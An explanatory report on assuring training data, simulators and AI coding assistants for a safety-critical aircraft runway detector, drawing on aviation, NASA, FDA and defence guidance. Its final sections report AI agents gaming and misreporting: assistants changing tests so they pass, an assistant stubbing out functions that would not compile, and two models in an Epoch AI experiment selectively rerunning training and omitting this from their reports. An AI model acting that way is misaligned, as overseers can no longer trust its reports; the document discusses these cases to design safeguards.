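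Curating the final test data separately is a better safeguard against that fault. Schmitt, Seifert and colleagues, in *The ML FMEA*, warn that a test set derived from the development data gives a false sense of reliability, and recommend collecting, creating and curating an independent one. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, likewise call it crucial that people independent of the network's development collect and manage the verification data. This safeguard fails if the second team reuses the first team's label converter, because the converter introduces the same fault into the test data.

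Guidance differs more on how much rigour the data needs. NASA's *Artificial Intelligence And Software Assurance*, a topic in the agency's software engineering handbook, is close to the strict form of the same-level rule. It tells managers to treat AI data as safety-critical in critical systems, and assurance staff to evaluate and approve all data preparation and validation processes. Evaluation data must meet the same quality principles as training data. The topic applies this guidance regardless of what a script can do wrong. It also recommends keeping AI out of safety-critical uses unless the responsible authority has approved a documented safety case.

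Nagy's scheme has 14 tasks and five levels, from "highly confident" at level 1 to "minimally confident" at level 5. Tasks 4 to 9 concern training data. For example, engineers rank the features that matter most for recognising each class, check that the training set reflects that ranking, and record how often data will be missing or sparse. All six tasks apply at levels 1 to 4, while work on the algorithm's code is no longer required from level 2 and work on its design from level 3. The scheme therefore still requires rigour in the data at levels where it no longer requires work on the code, which suits trained models. At level 5, only task 4, a general discussion of good practice, remains.

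In *Increasing Confidence in Machine Learned (ML) Functional Behavior*, Nagy (2021) supports measuring training data directly because tests of a network's output give no insight into the size and composition of its training set. These are Nagy's own views, not official Navy policy.

DO-200B, which covers aeronautical data such as navigation databases, also sets the rigour by how wrong data could affect a flight, using three data process assurance levels. It requires each organisation in the supply chain to preserve qualities such as accuracy, resolution and traceability. This works well for surveyed runway coordinates, because anyone can compare the delivered numbers with the survey, but a hand-drawn label on a foggy image has no original to compare it with.

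### Which data properties can developers check?

Paterson and colleagues ask developers to set requirements for the relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance of their data. ISO/PAS 8800, the specification on AI in road vehicles, also lists independence between datasets and traceability. Applied to the runway detector, these properties lead to quite different checks:

| Property | Requirement for the detector | How to check it |
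|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The camera and airports resemble those in service | Expert judgement |
| Completeness | The frames cover every listed combination of weather and light | Count them, though this can't reveal a condition that nobody listed |
| Accuracy | Labels mark the runway's true edges | Compare them with surveyed coordinates, or have people relabel a sample |
| Balance | There are enough frames of each runway type | Count them |
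| Independence | No flight appears in both sets | Compare flight records and search for near-copies |
| Traceability | Each frame leads back to a flight and a script version | Follow the records automatically |

*Measures and Metrics of ML Data and Models*, by US Army researchers Werner, Schumeg and colleagues, argues that the rigour required by *MIL-STD-882E* can extend to data. It describes six measures of data quality, each scored from 0 to 1, including the completeness of the data, the accuracy of its labels and the share of samples that are unique. A programme could set a minimum for each measure and accept or reject a dataset much as it does a component.

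However, a single number can mislead, because label accuracy would be 0.99 for both the careless slips and the mislabelled snow. Similarly, the same deviation can matter more or less depending on the task and the algorithm, according to research cited by Werner and colleagues. Developers should therefore calculate such measures separately for snow, fog, night and other conditions that affect safety.

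### Qualifying the script or checking the dataset

Qualifying a script provides evidence that it works for its stated use on any files it receives, while checking a dataset provides evidence about that dataset only. The network trains only on the dataset, so a fault in the script does no harm if the dataset is correct. Under DO-178C's usual reasoning, verifying the script's output therefore removes the need to qualify the script.

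This works better for datasets than for trained networks, because a program can check some properties of a dataset completely, such as whether any flight appears in both sets. The program should also look for near-copies, since one flight may appear under two names. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of images of discarded computer hardware, uses a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and treats images as near-copies if their fingerprints each differ from a common reference image's by at most six bits. Under a random split, 75% of test images had a near-copy in the training set. Keeping each group of near-copies on the same side of the split reduced this to zero, though that figure covers only the near-copies that the fingerprints detect.

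Any check of the output also has to compare it with the input. The script that deleted the unlabelled frames left a dataset with nothing visibly wrong. A reviewer can find the fault only by comparing the number of foggy frames before and after the script ran, or by reviewing a list of every deleted frame.

Labels are harder to check. If the developers can compare every label with surveyed coordinates, they don't need to qualify the labelling tool. Otherwise people have to relabel a random sample. They should do this without seeing the original labels, because Penquitt and colleagues found that annotators on some datasets tend to confirm a class that is already proposed. By the 3/*p* rule, a sample of 300 frames will probably include a fault that affects 1% of the dataset, but the developers should also sample each important condition separately. Software can't yet replace human relabelling,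 because in the same study, automatic methods that do well on artificially added label errors performed poorly on real ones.

Checking the dataset is therefore enough if the check covers every property that matters, doesn't share the script's likely faults and runs again whenever the files change. The developers can store a checksum with the approved files to confirm that the training framework reads exactly those files. The checking program would need TQL-5 at level C, like the program that checks the converter.

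Many projects use a script to alter the brightness of images during training and never save the altered versions. This leaves no dataset to check, so the developers have to test the script directly or make it save its output. The script affects only the training data, so a good test of the network at dusk offers some further protection against its errors. A script that labels new flights automatically every week is a stronger candidate for qualification because it affects both the training and test data. Qualifying it may well also cost less than a few months of weekly checks by hand.

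## Simulation models used for training and testing

Unlike curation scripts, which work on real camera images, a simulator creates images of approaches that nobody has flown, so the runway detector's developers may have no real image to compare with a simulated one. They can trust the simulator only if the program does what its specification requires (*code correctness*), the specification describes the world closely enough (*model validity*), and they use the simulator only in conditions where someone has shown it to be valid (*range of use*).

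### A correct program with the wrong lens

Every lens bends the picture slightly. In a simple model of this distortion, a point that belongs *d* pixels from the centre of the frame appears at a distance of

*d* × [1 + *k*(*d*/256)²]

where 256 is half the width of the detector's frames in pixels and *k* describes the lens. Suppose the simulator's specification gives *k* as −0.02, which somebody copied from the data sheet of a different lens, while the lens on the aircraft has a *k* of −0.06. Under the specification, a point that belongs at the edge of the frame should appear 250.9 pixels from the centre, and the simulator draws it exactly there. The real camera puts it at 240.6 pixels, about ten pixels further in. Halfway to the edge the difference is 1.3 pixels, and near the centre it disappears.

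Tests of the program will not reveal the error, because its output matches the specification. Testing the detector in the simulator won't reveal it either if the detector uses the same *k* to turn a marking into a direction for the crew's display, because the two mistakes cancel out there but not on a real approach. The error is greatest close to the ground, because the near corners of the runway move towards the edge of the frame as the aeroplane approaches.

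Suppose the developers correct *k* and compare simulated frames with recordings of 200 daytime approaches to dry runways. The runway edges agree to within a pixel. The developers then use the simulator to test the detector on wet runways at night, where lights reflect off the surface. The code is correct and the model is valid for dry runways in daylight, but nobody has shown that the model draws reflections properly.

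Tool qualification under DO-330 mainly deals with code correctness. The user must also validate the tool's requirements, which gives someone a chance to notice that a simulated camera has the wrong lens, but the qualification levels grade the work done on the tool, not how closely a simulated runway resembles a real one. NASA's software rules don't cover the credibility of a simulation's results either, so a project can comply with all of them and still fall short of the agency's simulation standard, as NASA (2026) warns in its simulation handbook.

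### How NASA grades a simulation

That standard, NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024), grew partly out of the investigation into the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. It has separate scales for the three properties, which NASA calls verification, validation and use assessment:

| Grade | Verification (code correctness) | Validation (model validity) | Use assessment (range of use) |
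|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Reliable checks of the whole model; all errors acceptable | Matches the real system in its operating environment, over its full range | Within the validated range and nearly identical to earlier uses |
| 3 | Rigorous checks; all important errors acceptable | Matches the real system in a representative environment, over much of its range | Within the verified range, with minor differences from earlier uses |
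| 2 | Documented checks; most important errors acceptable | Matches a similar system for some important outputs | Within the model's limits, with moderate differences |
| 1 | Informal checks | The concept and specification suit the problem | The right type of model, but a first use or a major departure |
| 0 | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence | Insufficient evidence |

The simulator with the wrong lens could get a 4 for verification, but no higher than a 1 for validation, because nobody has compared its frames with real ones. NASA advises against combining the grades, and here an average of 2.5 would hide the low validation grade.

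Verification also covers numerical error, which arises because a simulator calculates motion in small time steps. Developers can repeat a calculation with smaller and smaller steps and check how fast the error shrinks. If halving the step should in theory cut the error to a quarter but only cuts it in half, the code probably has a bug.

Two of NASA's definitions are rather lenient. A use can get grade 3 if it lies within the *verified* range, so a simulator whose code passed its tests on night scenes could get a 3 for night approaches without any comparison with real ones. Simulation and measurement also match, at minimum, if their uncertainty ranges overlap. For example, if the detector's estimated accuracy is 90% to 100% in simulation and 85% to 91% in flight, the results meet that minimum. A simulator with a wider uncertainty range would meet it more easily, so developers need a tolerance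 of their own, and NASA requires them to define in advance what counts as a good match.

How much of the standard a project should follow depends on two factors. One is the consequence of a wrong decision, and the other is the simulation's influence on that decision compared with other evidence. NASA combines them in a coloured matrix. Red means that the project should follow the whole standard, yellow leaves this to its managers and the agency's technical authority, and green means there is no pressing need. A misplaced runway on the level C display might count as a moderate consequence, and a crash caused by the level A autopilot would be catastrophic:

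| Evidence for approving the network | Level C display | Level A autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | Red | Red |
| Simulation balanced with some real tests | Yellow | Red |
| Mainly ample real flights | Green | Yellow |

Under the strict form of the same-level rule, the simulator would need level C throughout the first column and level A throughout the second. NASA's matrix also gives more weight to the worse consequence, but under it the same simulator can need full treatment for one decision and very little for another. Projects have to follow the standard only if a NASA directive requires it.

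### Medical devices and the cost of a wrong decision

Makers of medical devices use the same two factors. Their main standard is ASME V&V 40, which the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain its procedure, which would work as follows for the runway detector:

1. **State the question of interest.** Does the detector mark the runway's edges accurately enough on wet runways at night?
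2. **Define the context of use.** The developers will run 5,000 simulated approaches and combine the results with 20 recorded flights.
3. **Assess the model risk.** They combine the simulation's influence on the answer with the consequence of getting it wrong.
4. **Set credibility goals.** A higher risk calls for more rigorous verification and validation.
5. **Collect the evidence and judge its applicability.** They assess how close the conditions and outputs they compared are to the ones they care about.

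The last step covers more than weather and lighting. The developers might show that simulated and real frames have the same average brightness, but what matters is where the network marks the runway, and brightness is only indirect evidence of that.

The US medical device regulator, FDA, built on this standard in its guidance *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023). The guidance recommends that manufacturers judge whether the evidence is adequate when they plan the work and again when they have the results. In between, they can ask FDA whether the plan is sufficient. FDA's 2024 webinar on the guidance illustrates influence with software that simulates a patient. The software has low influence if a doctor also considers other information, but high influence if its output alone determines the treatment.

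The guidance covers models built from physical laws and excludes standalone machine learning. If the same division applied in aviation, it would cover the detector's simulator but not the detector's network. The FDA has written a separate draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, for AI models that support decisions about medicines. According to a summary by DiMe, a digital medicine society, the draft also bases risk on influence and consequence.

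This approach depends on developers assessing the simulation's influence honestly. If they have 20 recorded flights but none at night, the simulation is their only evidence for night approaches, even though they could describe it as supplementary overall. They should therefore assess its influence separately for each condition that affects safety.

### Training images and safety evidence

If the simulator supplies only the training images, tests on real images can expose its mistakes. For example, if it models the camera lens incorrectly, the network will misplace runway corners near the edge of the frame, and a test on held-back real frames will show the error. The developers can then correct the simulator and retrain the network. If the simulator also supplies the test images, the network may get a perfect score, and the mistake could go unnoticed until the aeroplane is in service.

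Tool standards and simulation standards rank training and testing uses in opposite orders. If a simulator is judged by its effects, as a curation script is, one used for a level C function would need TQL-3 if it makes training images but TQL-5 if it makes only test images. Under NASA's matrix and ASME V&V 40, a simulator that supplies the only safety evidence has the greater influence and needs the stronger case. The second ranking makes more sense for simulators because testing can reveal errors introduced in training, but often no later step can reveal errors in the testing.

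However, real tests can reveal errors in simulated training images only in the conditions that the test flights cover. Developers use simulators largely because some conditions are rare or dangerous to fly in. If they have no real recordings of engine failures in fog, for example, no later test checks the simulated images of them, whether those images are used for training or testing.

Simulated images may also lack the dirt, glare and electronic noise of a real camera. In its advice on AI models, NASA recommends checking whether training data are "too clean" for a model that will receive noisy inputs. Test images from the same simulator would be equally clean, so they wouldn't reveal the problem.

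The developers also cannot use the same flights both to adjust the simulator and to validate it. If they change *k* until simulated frames match 100 recorded approaches, close agreement with those approaches is to be expected. The FDA calls this adjustment "calibration" and reserves "validation" for comparisons with independent data.

Some simulators are themselves trained models. A network might learn to produce foggy scenes from clear ones. NASA says its simulation standard should work for most AI models that predict how a real system will respond, but may be less suitable for image generators that only support a project. A generator whose frames stand in for what the aircraft's camera would see seems to belong in the first group. Validating it may be hard because, as NASA notes, the training data behind even "open" models are often not public.

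### Measuring the gap between simulation and reality

Engineers can measure this gap directly if they can test the real object. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, did so for the titanium plates that surgeons use to repair broken ribs, which are much simpler than a runway scene. They simulated the plates with finite element analysis, which divides an object into many small pieces and calculates the forces on each. They then bent real plates in a standard laboratory test, and the simulation agreed with the results to within 5%.

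Park and Lee considered two uses of this simulation. In the first, it was the only evidence that extra screw holes would not weaken a plate. In the second, it supplemented physical tests of plates with a new curved shape. A wrong decision would have medium-severity consequences in both cases, but the simulation had more influence on the decision in the first. They carried out the stricter set of checks for both and varied only how close the agreement had to be, accepting errors of up to 10% for the curved plates.

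The simulation predicted that the extra holes would cause a change of less than 0.2%. Its known error was up to 25 times larger, so this prediction is useful only if the error is almost the same with and without the extra holes. That's plausible for such similar plates, but Park and Lee didn't bend any plates with the extra holes, and they acknowledge that physical tests would add evidence. They also validated the simulation under only one test condition, which earns the lowest grade on the ASME scale for that factor.

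The detector's developers could make a similar comparison by recreating 1,000 recorded frames in the simulator, with the same position, time and weather, and running the network on both versions. Suppose it fails on 50 real frames and 50 simulated ones, so its accuracy is 95% on each set. If only ten of the real failures also occur on the matching simulated frames, the simulator did not reproduce the other 40. The developers therefore have to compare results for individual frames as well as averages.

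Running more simulated approaches doesn't close the gap. A real approach can fail only if its simulated counterpart also fails or the two disagree, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of disagreement

If the detector completes 300,000 simulated approaches without a failure, the 3/*p* rule puts the simulated failure rate below 1 in 100,000. If the developers also fly 300 of these approaches and find no disagreement with the simulator, the rule puts the disagreement rate below 1 in 100. The two limits add up to a limit of about 1 in 100 on the real failure rate, which 300 successful real approaches would have supported without any simulation. Simulation is more useful for finding failures than for proving that they are rare. To claim a lower failure rate, developers need a physical reason to believe that the simulator stays accurate where they have not compared it with real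 flight.

Neural networks make it harder to compare simulated scenes with real ones because small changes in an image can change the network's output. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) lists this sensitivity among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from individual tests. A simulated frame may therefore look right to a person but produce a different output than the real scene would.

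The department wants test teams to take part from early in development and to use simulation to complement and improve live testing. It also wants a continuous record of the core tests needed to validate and accredit simulations. The guidebook briefly covers simulation for testing machine learning, but the department has deferred fuller guidance on verifying, validating and accrediting data and models to later releases, as its policies develop. NASA's handbook recommends the defence standard MIL-STD-3022 as a template for documenting this work.

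### The loss of the Sleipner platform

On 23 August 1991, the construction company Norwegian Contractors was lowering the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform into a fjord near Stavanger before attaching its deck. The base was 110 metres high and had 24 large hollow cells. Small triangular shafts between the cells, called tricells, were open to the sea, so their walls had to hold back the water. One wall failed under the pressure of about 65 metres of water. All 22 people aboard escaped before the base sank. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) puts the total economic loss at about $700 million.

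The designers had calculated the forces with NASTRAN, an established finite element program. They represented the tricell wall with four elements, down from six in an earlier version, and some were skewed. As a result, they underestimated the shear force, which pushes one part of a wall sideways past another. Wackers (2004), in *Resonating Cultures*, gives the underestimate as 43%, and an extract from a report by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF gives 47%. Even at 43%, the real force was about 1.75 times the calculated one (1 ÷ 0.57), which is more than a safety factor of 1.5 can cover.

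SINTEF traced this error to the way the elements approximated the wall. The designers had chosen those elements, so even the strictest qualification of NASTRAN would not have revealed the problem. NASA now tells projects that use general-purpose programs to assess both the program and the model they build with it.

Ivar (1997) attributes the loss to both the inaccurate analysis and an unfortunate arrangement of the steel reinforcement. According to Collins and colleagues, the rules for calculating the wall's strength implied it would hold until the water reached 120 metres, almost twice the depth at which it failed. The load and strength calculations were therefore both wrong, and both made the wall look safer than it was.

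The analysis had passed several checks. Veritec, which reviewed the work, raised concerns about irregular elements. Consultants examined them and proposed changes elsewhere, but the design team left the irregular elements in the tricells unchanged. Their angles were well inside the limit in the team's NASTRAN handbook, some engineers had used similar elements for steel structures, and reviewers had approved similar ones in the domes of an earlier platform. None of this showed that the elements would give accurate results in a concrete tricell wall.

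Wackers argues that the designers made no error by the standards of the time, because they broke no fixed rule and their choices passed every review. His account relies partly on the design team's own defence during a legal dispute, so it may be too generous to them. But if it is right, following the accepted process was not enough to make the analysis reliable.

The builder tested eight full-scale sections only after the loss, and the tests confirmed the causes, according to Draugen Industriminne's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). For the replacement, engineers went back to hand calculations and had built most of the structure before the new computer results were ready.

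The designers had also used software to choose the critical places for engineers to check by hand. Because the software underestimated the load and overestimated the strength, it left the ends of the tricell walls off the list. The runway detector's developers could repeat this mistake if they flew only the approaches that looked difficult in the simulator. If the simulator used the wrong lens, it would show no problem near the edge of the frame, so they might never test there. They can avoid this by choosing some test flights at random, and by photographing a printed grid with the aircraft's own camera to check the lens without the simulator.

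## AI coding assistants as development tools

The runway detector's developers write many of these programs themselves, including the splitting script, the test harness and the short programs that check other tools. They may now hand that work to a coding assistant, which uses a language model (a neural network trained on large amounts of text and code) to turn plain-language instructions into code. Some assistants work as agents, which also run the code, read the error messages and change files until the task is finished.

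AI coding assistants are already in wide use. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports that most people at leading AI companies now code entirely through AI systems and increasingly use them to write tests and check code. According to Boeing's *Shaping AI for the Sky* (2025), the company's software engineers have a Code Assistant, one of more than 70 generative AI applications at Boeing.

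Under DO-178C, an assistant needs qualification only if it replaces required work and nobody verifies its output. For the level C detector, the result depends on what the assistant writes:

| Program | Example of a fault | Assistant's level if nobody verifies the code |
|---|---|---|
| Inference code | Handles the borders of an image wrongly | TQL-3 |
| Label converter | Drops the labels of distant runways | TQL-3, if classified by its effects |
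| Test harness | Leaves out frames on which the detector crashed | None |

The last row follows from DO-330, which requires no qualification for the tools used to develop a TQL-5 tool such as the harness. An assistant could therefore write the harness without anyone reading the code, as long as the harness passes its black-box tests. This is the most worrying of the three cases because so much depends on the harness's score.

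### What a frozen model restores

The developers could try to qualify the assistant itself. They would download a model with public weights, keep that copy unchanged and fix all its settings. This solves some of the problems with qualification, but not the most important ones.

A tool needs **stated requirements**. The vendor of a conventional code generator can specify what code each diagram symbol should produce. An assistant accepts any text, and most requests have many acceptable answers and many subtly wrong ones. For example, "Split the frames into a training set and a test set" doesn't specify whether frames from one flight may go into both sets. The National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025) sees no reason to expect AI to handle such ambiguity better than human programmers do. Freezing the model doesn't remove the ambiguity, because it is in the request.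 At TQL-5, the developers could at least define a narrow use, such as converting labels between two named file formats. At TQL-3, the model's makers would have to write requirements covering everything the model can do.

Qualification also assumes repeatable output. A language model writes code in small pieces called tokens. It gives each candidate for the next token a score *z*, and the program picks one at random with a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is a setting called the temperature. If "<" scores 2.0 and "<=" scores 1.9, and no other token is plausible, the program picks "<" 52% of the time at *T* = 1 and 73% of the time at *T* = 0.1. At *T* = 0, the program always picks the token with the highest score, which here is "<". Rounding can still change which token is picked when two scores are almost equal, but developers who control the hardware and software can prevent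 that.

A frozen model can be repeatable, but it will then also repeat its mistakes, such as using the wrong operator where "<=" was correct. In *AI-Based Tooling*, a talk from the aerospace software supplier Wind River, Charrier (2026) asks whether an AI tool can earn certification credit without human involvement when its results are probabilistic. Removing the randomness would answer only part of that question. Tests of a code generator carry over to new diagrams because the generator applies the same rule to the same symbol each time. An AI assistant may write a correct script when asked to "split by flight" and a faulty one when asked to "keep flights separate", so passing 1,000 test requests is much weaker evidence that it will handle the next one correctly.

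Keeping the assistant at a **fixed version** is easier. Vendors of online assistants can update or withdraw a model, but a local copy stays the same. The draft railway amendment suggests keeping a local copy of cloud-based tools that change. An agent's behaviour also depends on the files it reads and the programs it runs, so the developers would have to preserve those too. In most projects, preserving the code that the assistant wrote is more useful, since the developers have tested that code.

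Finally, users have to analyse a tool's **known problems**. If a compiler's bug list shows that one version mishandles a certain kind of loop, users can avoid such loops. An AI assistant's known problems are tendencies, such as inventing a function that doesn't exist or changing a test so that it passes. Freezing the model keeps these tendencies stable, so a list of them stays useful, but users can't predict from the list which requests will trigger them.

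### How often the code is wrong

The best-known defect counts are old. The National Academies cite one study that found common security weaknesses in roughly 40% of the code from GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, and another that found them in 24% to 29% of AI-written code in public projects. In a third study, programmers who used a 2022 model wrote less secure code than those who worked without it.

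Assistants have improved a great deal since then. On SWE-bench, a set of software tasks, the best result was 64.6% in March 2025, according to the National Academies. Clark reports 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, and considers the benchmark practically exhausted. The old defect rates are therefore a poor guide to current models. The new scores can't replace them, because a benchmark counts a task as solved when its tests pass, and those tests may miss a safety fault.

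*Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models* (2025) is closer to safety-critical work. It compares checksum code written by five assistants for compliance with MISRA C++, a set of coding rules for critical systems. This is a useful check, but a program can follow every rule and still calculate the wrong checksum. A checksum is also a short, standard routine with many published examples, whereas the detector's label converter has to handle one company's file format and its exceptions, which were not in any model's training data.

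### Qualifying the checker instead

The main alternative is to leave the assistant unqualified and verify everything it produces with a qualified program. The developers have already used this approach for the converter. Its great advantage is that nobody needs to understand how the assistant works, but its value depends on how good the check is.

Code review works for small programs. An engineer can read a 40-line script that splits the data in a few minutes, and the overlap count will catch any flight that appears in both sets, whoever wrote the script. Review is harder when the code looks right. EASA warns that people may trust AI output too much and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. Those warnings concern people who use AI in operation, but they apply equally to an engineer who approves many scripts a day.

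Generated tests can be valuable if they come from the requirements. If the assistant derives them from its own code, they may only confirm what the code does. Suppose a marking counts as correct if it is within 6 pixels of the runway's edges. The developers mean every edge, but the assistant writes a harness that averages the four errors. A marking with errors of 2, 3, 2 and 13 pixels then passes because the average is 5. If the same assistant writes the tests, it will probably treat that pass as correct. The tests can then run every line of the harness without failing.

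Planting faults in the harness won't reveal that it calculates the wrong thing. Tests that expect an average will catch a miscalculated one, but they will still pass if averaging was the wrong choice. Jama Software's *AI-Generated Code Risks* contrasts tests written by the model that wrote the code with tests that are linked to reviewed requirements and, at higher SILs and ASILs, independent. Having a second model write the tests gives some protection, but it may have learned the same habits from similar training data. It is safer for an engineer to work out the expected answers for a few cases by hand before the assistant writes anything.

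Some tools also automatically repair tests that fail. *Addressing NASA Concerns About LLM Use in Safety-Critical Development* (Kirilenko, 2025), an article from the testing-tool vendor Parasoft, recommends recording each repair beside the original failure and having a person approve it. Otherwise the tool could remove the only sign of a real fault.

Formal proofs are the strongest case for the approach. The assistant writes a program along with a proof that it has a certain property, and the developers run a small proof checker on it, such as the one for the Kind 2 model checker. The checker rejects wrong proofs, so the assistant's failed attempts do no harm. At level C, the checker would need to be qualified to TQL-5.

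The idea of verifying generated code is older than language models. Tech Briefs, a magazine on NASA technology, describes AutoCert, a plug-in that formally verifies automatically generated code and produces a certificate that others can check independently. Conventional generators write code in regular patterns, from which AutoCert can infer the logical statements that the proof needs. An AI assistant's code is less regular, but the assistant can propose those statements itself.

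The survey *ESBMC* (Dantas, Cordeiro and Junior, 2026) describes a model checker of the same name that works with language models. ESBMC follows a program through a limited number of steps, *k*, and searches for an input that breaks a stated property. If it finds one, a language model can propose a repair and ESBMC can check the new version. This search would miss a fault that appears only after step *k*, so ESBMC can also try to show that whenever the property has held for *k* steps in a row, it holds at the next one. The survey, written partly by the tool's lead developer, still lists compliance with safety standards as an open challenge. ESBMC is also a large program, which makes it harder to trust than a small proof checker.

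A proof shows only that the code satisfies the properties its developers stated. For example, they might require that no flight appears in both the training and test sets. A script that discards every frame satisfies this, and so does one that leaves the test set empty, so the developers also need to state that every frame ends up in exactly one set and that a fifth of the flights go to testing. Nobody has a formula for other requirements, such as "this label marks the runway", so a proof can show that the converter preserved a label but not that the label was right.

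### A port of 535,000 lines in 11 days

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) shows how much code one engineer can now produce. In May 2026, Sumner used Claude, Anthropic's model, to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Translating its 535,496 lines took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who had access to a pre-release model.

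About 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For each piece of code, one copy wrote the translation, at least two others looked for faults, and another applied the corrections. The reviewing copies saw the changes but not the writer's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught serious errors, including code that released the same memory twice.

At its peak, the system wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. If a careful engineer can review 200 lines an hour, keeping up would have taken 390 engineers. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take one engineer about 5,000 hours to review, or roughly three working years. Sumner estimates that translating Bun by hand would have taken three engineers a year, so a full human review would have used up the labour the assistant saved. Sumner instead read a lot of the code and checked that the reviewing copies were catching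 discrepancies.

Unlike most new software projects, this one had an old program that showed what the new one should do, much as a trained network does for a converter. It also had Bun's existing test suite, which didn't depend on the programming language and made more than a million checks on each of the main platforms. Even so, when some functions wouldn't compile, the assistant at one point replaced them with empty ones. Sumner changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within hours.

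The new version passed every test before Sumner merged it, but it introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. In one case, a line that looked almost the same in both languages did its work inside a debugging check. Rust removes such checks from the release version, so only the debugging version behaved correctly. A reviewer who compared the two lines could easily have approved the translation. In another case, a temporary value left in the code cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, a limit that real projects reached.

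Nineteen faults is a small number for a program of this size, and the new version also fixes 128 older bugs, which is an excellent result for a JavaScript tool. Flight software would also need evidence that each part of the code traces to a requirement, which a test suite carried over from the old version doesn't provide. The detector's new data scripts would have no old version or existing test suite.

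More output also gives reviewers more to check. If an assistant makes half as many mistakes per line as an engineer, but the team produces ten times as many lines, reviewers who miss the same share of mistakes will let through five times as many. Hurried reviewers will probably miss a larger share. A project can avoid this by limiting the amount of generated code to what its checks can handle.

### An agent's account of its own work

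An agent that also runs the tests and writes the report may overstate its results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by the research group Epoch AI. Two models each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time to invent a training method that would match a recent human-designed method they hadn't seen. Neither came close, but both reported inflated results.

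The two models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look better by chance. Their transcripts show that both had identified this problem and went ahead anyway. One described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the network). Its report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and the other model's report omitted them. The researchers had to check every result themselves.

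The same behaviour would undermine the detector's evidence. If the accuracy of identical training runs varies with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, the best of ten runs will on average score about 0.8 points above the mean by luck alone. An agent that reports only the best run gives a false impression, even though it hasn't invented the number. Owen and Bye leave open how far the behaviour they describe was deliberate cheating or confusion. The difference hardly matters for assurance, because the developers can't rely on the report in either case.

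Engineers can rely on records that the AI coding agent can't change. A separate program should log every training run, including failed ones, and run the final test on frames the agent has never been able to read. The agent should also have no control over the test harness or its expected answers. It may still write the summary, but an engineer should compare each figure with the log.

Safety arguments written by language models also need careful review. Kirilenko summarises a NASA paper that found language models inventing references and misquoting regulations. The paper recommends treating any assurance argument from a language model as experimental and having qualified engineers review it line by line.

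### Positions of regulators and public bodies

EASA has the most direct position on AI tools. Its September 2026 principle, written specifically for them, is that fully and independently verified tools may need no qualification, and the agency wants each area of aviation to apply its own risk-based test. Detailed rules will take longer. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate strand of EASA's work for 2024 to 2027. The agency's first proposed AI rules cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI for a later extension, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*.

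In the United States, the FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) set an interim policy for the agency's own employees and contractors, so it did not cover manufacturers' coding tools. In its commentary *BWB and AI* (2026), the consultancy JDA Solutions expects the FAA to treat AI output as design data that must meet existing requirements, not as a substitute for engineering judgement. If so, AI-written inference code for the detector would have to meet level C like any other code.

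NASA's existing rules on generated code are a starting point for AI coding assistants. *SWE-146* requires a project to hold generated code to the standards for handwritten code, describe what it will use the code for, keep the tool's inputs and outputs under version control, set rules for manual changes, and compare actual use with the plan. These requirements also suit an assistant, provided that the saved inputs include the prompts and every file the assistant read.

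NASA's *Auto-Generation Software Inputs* defines auto-generated software as the translation of a model of the system's behaviour into code, and a prompt is rarely such a model. The page requires suppliers to give NASA electronic access to the inputs, partly so that engineers can change them and generate the code again. That works with a diagram and a conventional generator, but a small change to a prompt could produce a completely different program, and the engineers would have to verify all of it again.

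US Department of Defense guidance on AI code generation calls for its software teams to have validation, an auditable record and limits on use. The National Academies declined to recommend how defence programmes should use AI, because the technology was changing too fast. Their general advice to prefer automatically verified evidence to documents checked by hand suits AI-written code particularly well.

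### Whether full verification is enough

Supporters of allowing assistants can point out that nobody qualifies human programmers. Aviation standards rely on reviews and tests to find programmers' mistakes, and most projects rely on the same checks to find compiler errors. Supporters can argue that these checks should also be good enough for code written by an assistant. Assistants can also make better checks practical. A team without a month to write a second, independent converter might now get one in a day and compare it with the first.

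Opponents can reply that the checks earned their record on human mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby note that DO-178C has a good record but no explicit argument for why its methods work. The methods may work partly because programmers understood their code, noticed gaps in the requirements and asked about them. An assistant often fills such a gap with a plausible guess and leaves no record of the decision, so the reviewer has to discover the gap. If the checks depend on the programmer's understanding, applying all of them to AI-written code may still give less confidence than applying them to human-written code.

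The opponents' argument is strongest where the checks are weak. Separate programs can completely check the results of the splitting script and the converter, so it matters little who wrote the code. The inference code needs ordinary level C verification by people who have time to do it, with tests that the assistant didn't derive from its own code. The harness should be checked more thoroughly than the TQL-5 rules require. An engineer should read all of it and calculate some of its expected scores by hand, including the score for the marking with one edge 13 pixels off.
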